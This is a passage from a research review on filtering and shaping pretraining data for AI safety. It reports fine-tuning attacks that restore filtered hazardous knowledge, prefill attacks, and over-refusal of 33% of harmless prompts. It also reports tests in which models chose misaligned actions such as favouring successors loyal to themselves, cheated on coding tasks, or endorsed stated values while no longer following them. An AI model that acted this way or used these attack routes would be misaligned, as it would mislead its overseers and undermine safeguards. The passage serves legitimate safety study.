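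| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the required fine-tuning by about 20. Restoring medicine to this model therefore took much more fine-tuning than teaching it to a filtered one, so suppression had done more than leave the model without medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi don't know what change inside the network slowed its later learning, but they suggest that suppression may rearrange how the model represents medicine and neighbouring subjects.

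General performance hardly fell, but performance in biology fell somewhat more than it did with document filtering alone. Optimizers keep running averages of past updates, and when both kinds of step shared these averages, the model became far worse at biology. It also looked much worse at medicine, but nearly all of that extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, so a safeguard can look stronger in an ordinary test without being more durable.

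Even with suppression, an attacker could reach the unfiltered model's level with 2.09 million tokens, roughly 15 or 20 books' worth of text and about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining text. Token filtering also matched suppression on medical questions by the end of the longest attack, although on medical papers the token-filtered model had reached the unfiltered model's level much sooner. Combining the two methods may be the most promising next step, but the researchers have not tried it.

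### Why the estimates of resistance differ so much

Filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning in one study, relearned a subject after about 90 million in another, and reached the target after 100,000 in a third. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted as recovery. The range is too wide to be explained by differences in model size.

Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on educational web pages and then fine-tuned on medical papers. Their target was the unfiltered model's prediction error on such papers before any fine-tuning. A model can lower its error quickly by learning the layout and common phrases of medical papers, without learning much medicine. The figure of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short book, therefore doesn't show that one book restores the missing medical knowledge. The unfiltered model's error after fine-tuning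 on the same papers would be a fairer target.

Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for both stages, so their models had less to gain from learning a new style. The full dataset contained about 137 million biology tokens, and the filtered models needed 62 to 67 percent of that number to catch up. This is close to what we would expect if they were learning biology almost from the beginning, with some help from their general command of English.

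O'Brien and colleagues set a harder test by asking about specialist facts. A model can be trained on many papers in a field and still not retain the detail an exam question requires. Their result is probably the most relevant to dangers that depend on exact knowledge, but it covers only one exam and a few attack settings.

All of these results fit the view that fine-tuning can add knowledge as well as bring out what a model already has, but that adding it takes more training. Filtering makes an ability harder to acquire but doesn't permanently prevent it. Outside human language, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that a genome model regained some excluded abilities through further training.

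### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best on precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. If a fact appears in a few thousand papers, removing those papers may keep the model from learning it. A skill such as finding errors in a program draws on much of what a model learns from code, so no small set of documents contains it. Tendencies differ from both facts and skills, and filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably make a model harder to misuse.

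Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, is a large-scale example of the difficulty with skills. The model has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the RL tasks but kept general programming. It said it did not want to release open weights with stronger cyber abilities than any existing model.

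Leaving hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training had a modest effect on its hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks on a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the earlier Kimi K3. Leaving the material out doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Training on other material accounted for the remaining 48 points of improvement.

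This isn't a clean test of filtering from the start of pretraining. According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, with much more RL across hundreds of kinds of task. If K3 had already learned about computer security in pretraining, stronger general programming could have helped it use that knowledge, which would be elicitation. Alternatively, the new training may have taught programming skills that also work for hacking, which would be closer to composition or new machinery. The published scores fit both explanations.

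Removing a subject from post-training did not keep the related ability from growing. To make a model bad at hacking, a developer might have to give up much of its programming skill, which is one of the main reasons people use these models. In biology, filtering pretraining data may do less harm to other abilities where a dangerous task depends on facts that few other tasks need. But as models get better at reasoning, they may work out some of the missing facts from the general science that has to stay in the training data.

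### Labelling errors

A filter can miss relevant documents or remove harmless ones, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Shilov and colleagues report that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier has a precision of only 44 percent at a recall of 98 percent, meaning that it catches 98 percent of the relevant documents, but 56 percent of what it flags is harmless. In a dataset of 100 million documents, of which 1 million are relevant, such a filter would remove 980,000 relevant documents and about 1.25 million harmless ones. It would miss 20,000 relevant documents, which is close to the 24,453 that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack.

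The effect of the missed documents is uncertain. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their filter's labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by filtering more aggressively, which removes nearly all the text on the target subject but leaves enough other text for a sufficiently large model to learn the other subjects. At the sizes they tested, though, this also made the models worse in general.

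An imperfect filter may work better or worse on larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. But Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning showing that the number of bad documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a filter that misses a fixed percentage of harmful documents would become less effective as datasets grow, because it would let more of them through. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their trend might reverse in models large enough to learn a dangerous ability from a few examples. The controlled experiments can't settle this because their models were all less than a hundredth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

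Suppression adds a further risk. If a filter wrongly removes a harmless document, the model only loses what it would have learned from it, but if that document also becomes a suppression example, training makes the model worse at the document's subject.

Outsiders can't easily check how well companies handle these problems. Several leading developers have said they filter harmful content out of their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, as of 2025 none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it tested the result.

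### Lost benign uses

Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people who work on medicine, public health or computer security, and even a perfect filter would take it from all of them. Moonshot argues that open models improve security by helping organizations inspect their own software, but a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may well be worse at finding them too. The benchmarks in these studies measure little of this loss, because the researchers mostly check that performance holds up in other subjects.

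A company with a closed model can avoid some of the loss by keeping two versions, a filtered one for the public and a full one for vetted users. SGTM would produce both in a single training run, because deleting the reserved weights turns the full model into the filtered one. Rathi and Radford instead suggest training the filtered model first and adding the missing subject afterward. They expect this to be fairly efficient for a developer who has the data and computing power, but still expensive for an attacker. However, knowledge added this late may not work as well as knowledge from pretraining. With either method, the company also has to protect the full version from theft.

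The developer of an open model can't make this distinction between users. Once the weights are public, a hospital and an attacker have the same model, and either can try to teach it what the filter removed. A hospital is more likely to have the necessary data and specialists, which is probably the best argument that filtering hinders attackers more than legitimate users. But the experiments so far measure how many tokens relearning takes, not who could obtain them.

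## Pretraining data and a model's tendencies

A developer who wants to keep a model from learning a fact can look for the documents that contain it. The documents that make a model abusive, or willing to help with a crime, are much harder to find. Developers also usually want the model to recognize bad behaviour, so that it can moderate a forum or refuse a harmful request. If post-training mostly changes when a model uses its abilities, it depends on the model having some internal signal that a request is harmful or a sentence is abusive. Removing every bad example from the pretraining data could weaken that signal and make the model harder to control.

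Experiments support this prediction for toxic language and refusals, but not in every case. Adding text that shows good behaviour has generally helped more than removing text that shows bad behaviour. How much of the benefit survives later training varies widely.

### Toxic text and later control

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further pretraining made language models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but that some prompts could still make them do so. Many developers therefore filter toxic text out of the pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues instead added more of it.

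Their reasoning starts from the idea that a network with more concepts than dimensions has to represent some of them along overlapping directions. They measured the entanglement of a concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j,

where each v is a direction of length 1 in the activations. Suppose the directions for toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also pushes them 0.8 units away from informality. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only a quarter as large. In a toy network, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and became less so as the team added examples.

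They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text. They added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of each model's training data. Probes on the attention heads were about one percentage point more accurate at detecting toxic text in the 25 percent model than in the clean one, and more heads had very accurate probes. The table compares the clean model with the 10 percent model on two sets of prompts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

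| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
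| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean one but was less toxic after every treatment. Comparing the two at the same steering strength overstates its advantage, because medium and strong steering damaged the 4chan model more. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen, but the two were about equal on RealToxicityPrompts. The DPO result is more convincing because the two models' losses are nearly the same and DPO doesn't require finding a steering direction.

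A clearer representation of toxicity can't be the whole explanation. The models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan data rose, but steering worked best at about 10 percent and less well beyond that.

### Filtering, rewriting and labelling

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied what developers should do with harmful text besides deleting it. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. They then gave each model the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and fine-tuned it on grade-school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics fine-tuning.

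| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8 |
| Plus rewritten versions of mildly harmful documents | 33.6 |
| Plus refusals based on the most harmful documents | 25.1 |
| Plus articles explaining why such requests are wrong | 20.0 |

The rewriting kept the information but changed how the text presented it. For example, a web page displaying a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The last step, which Maini and colleagues call moral education, lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the refusals (8.5) or the rewriting (10.2), although they credit it with the largest gain. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the table can't show what moral education would do alone.

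Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. The five-point difference could be chance, but Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They started the rewriting and refusals at the beginning of pretraining, after 20 percent of it, after 60 percent, or never. Before any post-training, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. The two studies share most of their researchers and data, so they are not independent.

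Maini and colleagues also labelled harmful text by inserting a special warning token throughout it. When the finished model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning token. With SafeBeam, only about 8 percent of harmful requests succeeded. This is a clear case of regulation because the model can still produce harmful text, and its ability to recognize such text helps it avoid doing so.

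Sam and colleagues found that models trained on labelled data from the start of pretraining separated safe and harmful text most cleanly in their activations, and were the safest when decoded with SafeBeam. Under ordinary sampling, however, models that first saw the interventions after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining tended to be safer. A clear representation of harm therefore seems to help most when the decoding method uses it.

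Some of the measured safety came from refusing too much. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found that Maini and colleagues' released model refused 33 percent of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of the paper's own models of that size. Different post-training cut the refusal rate to 17 percent, but harmful requests then succeeded more often.

Filtering can also fail because the model infers what the filter removed. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Their filter removed statements such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B", which would tell someone who wants to cause harm which drug to use. It kept "drug B leads to heart failure", because patients need to know about side effects. The model inferred the removed statements from the ones that remained. After safety training,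 it still gave harmful answers 31 percent of the time when an attacker supplied the first words of the answer, and 43 percent after fine-tuning on harmless data. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero, but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73 to 54 percent.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text contains a lot of fiction and commentary about dangerous AI. If a model learns from this text how an AI is expected to act, it may act that way. This effect is known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

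Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary text, and another used text from which a word filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1 percent of artificial documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. Each model, acting as an AI assistant, then chose between two actions, such as designing a successor loyal to its developers or one loyal to the model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

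| Pretraining text | Scenarios in the documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The results for new scenarios rule out simple memorization. But Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, so a model could do well on both by learning which kind of option sounds like a responsible AI.

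Much of the effect remained after SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time and the model with good examples 9 percent. The gap was 25 points, down from 36 before post-training. This test is somewhat unfair, because the post-training safety data covered misuse and toxic language, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking.

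After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. This is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AI characters in their training data. Training on examples of well-behaved AI did not protect the model from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning.

### A replication with mostly null results

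OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, repeats part of this work on a model similar to o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. Midtraining is a stage late in pretraining or just after it, when developers often add specialized text. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, another on the same amount of their bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

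The models still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but by less than in the original study. In realistic conversations, the models trained on the two kinds of document behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third copy. When the three models worked as agents, for instance on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

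OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently in later training. This would also explain why Tice and colleagues' bad examples led to better behaviour after post-training. OpenAI also raises the less welcome possibility that the documents help a model notice that it is being tested.

### Does a model need to know what to avoid?

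Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI made the model behave better, whereas Maini and colleagues found that removing harmful text made things worse. The tests may explain the difference. Tice and colleagues' questions describe both actions in full, and the model only has to choose one. To refuse harmful requests, a model has to distinguish them from harmless ones, which is harder if it has rarely seen anything harmful.

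Even then, the model may not need to understand what it refuses. Rathi and Radford's filtered model learned to decline medical questions, probably by recognising their unfamiliar words. They contrast this with the findings on toxicity. A request for help with harassment may use only everyday words. So the regulation account seems right that a model needs some way to tell which requests to refuse, but knowledge of the bad behaviour is only one way to do this.

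Filtering may also backfire because it removes useful information and variety along with the harmful text. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a moderate amount of 4chan text improved the model's score on a general knowledge exam. The gains from adding text may also come mainly from demonstrations of good behaviour. The refusals in Maini and colleagues' data show the model what to do, as well as what harm looks like. An experiment could separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the harmful text by adding harmful text with a neutral label to one model's training data and the same text with a good response to another's, while keeping the total amount of data equal.

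### Whether starting early helps

Minder and colleagues tried to give models an assistant's character from the beginning of pretraining. They took about 10 percent of the documents, half of them harmful, and inserted a short comment into each. In the comments, a first-person speaker judges the text according to a written set of values. They trained some models on the comments throughout pretraining and others on the same comments only near the end.

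In Minder and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models, starting the comments early rather than late reduced risky choices in new moral dilemmas by about 19 percentage points, but late comments protected against jailbreaks at least as well. At 1.7 billion parameters, the early start reduced risky choices by only about 4 points, so the effect may depend on model size. Tice and colleagues found little advantage in starting early. After post-training, their model that saw good examples throughout training made misaligned choices 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for one that saw them only in a final billion tokens. The two studies' results may differ because they used different tests or types of text.

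The early values were also somewhat durable. Fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened every model's values, but the early ones remained stronger. Refusals were not durable, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. However, the team measured values by the probabilities models gave to fixed options, since small models often hedge when they write freely. The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training with responses in the same character, which suggests post-training still determined whether the model used its early values.

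Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how easily later training can override a tendency that comes from documents. They invented a shipping world in which an AI assigns crews to voyages, either by following a charter based on fairness or by hiring the cheapest crew. A model with about 110 billion parameters read 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter. The team then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the assignments with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13 percent.

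This is less surprising than it looks from the ratio of 164 examples to 190 million tokens, because the other 8,028 assignments fitted both motives and only the 164 favored one over the other. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation, much as before, so someone who only asked about its values would have missed the change. It had kept the knowledge but stopped acting on it, so fine-tuning can regulate a motive learned from pretraining-style documents just as it regulates a skill.

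### Cost, precision and correction

Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs, or $60,000 at $3 an hour, for a model far smaller than current commercial ones. A developer who finds a mistake in the data has to pay for another run. Adding documents only in the final billion tokens would take about 36 GPU hours if compute is proportional to tokens, but Minder and colleagues' results suggest that late additions may not change a model's values as much. The added documents also lowered the average scores of Tice and colleagues' models on general tests by 2 to 4 points.

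Post-training is usually more precise. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of five charter rules, the models learned those rules fully whether or not they had also been trained on documents about the charter. For two other rules that appeared only in the documents, training on the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one, a useful but unreliable effect. In a separate test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of its rules made models follow the others less often, even though the documents had described all of the rules.

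The argument for shaping a model's tendencies in pretraining is that broad exposure should produce behaviour that carries over to new situations. Post-training can also produce such behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that RL on realistic scenarios improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

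Nobody has yet compared the stages fairly by giving two models the same examples and the same amount of training, one during pretraining and the other afterwards. Maini and colleagues came close by comparing a model trained with warning tokens in pretraining to one that got them only in fine-tuning. Harmful requests succeeded 8 percent of the time with the first model and about 30 percent with the second, but the first was trained on far more labelled text. Anthropic found that midtraining on documents about a model's intended values, followed by fine-tuning, reduced misbehaviour in agent tests more than fine-tuning alone. This held with anywhere from 1,250 to 80,000 fine-tuning examples. The documents therefore helped, but the result doesn't show that they helped more than the same amount of extra post-training would have.

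Once a model is in use, post-training is the only practical way to correct it. In Minder and colleagues' chemistry experiment, mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the success rate of harmful requests at about 2 percent. Values from early pretraining may be harder to adjust, since raising the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 percent barely changed their models' scores on the values tests. This persistence is useful if the developer chose the values well, but it could make a mistake discovered later hard to fix.

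A developer who releases the weights can't make such corrections to other people's copies. Li, Tang and colleagues trained a model throughout pretraining to check its own text for harm at regular intervals. After hostile fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers stayed at 7 percent when the developer controlled the fine-tuning service and could add safety examples and prompt the model to start checking. Without those controls, the rate rose to 79.5 percent. The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted hostile fine-tuning much better because they lacked the facts the attacker wanted, whereas an attacker only had to stop Li, Tang and colleagues' model from checking.
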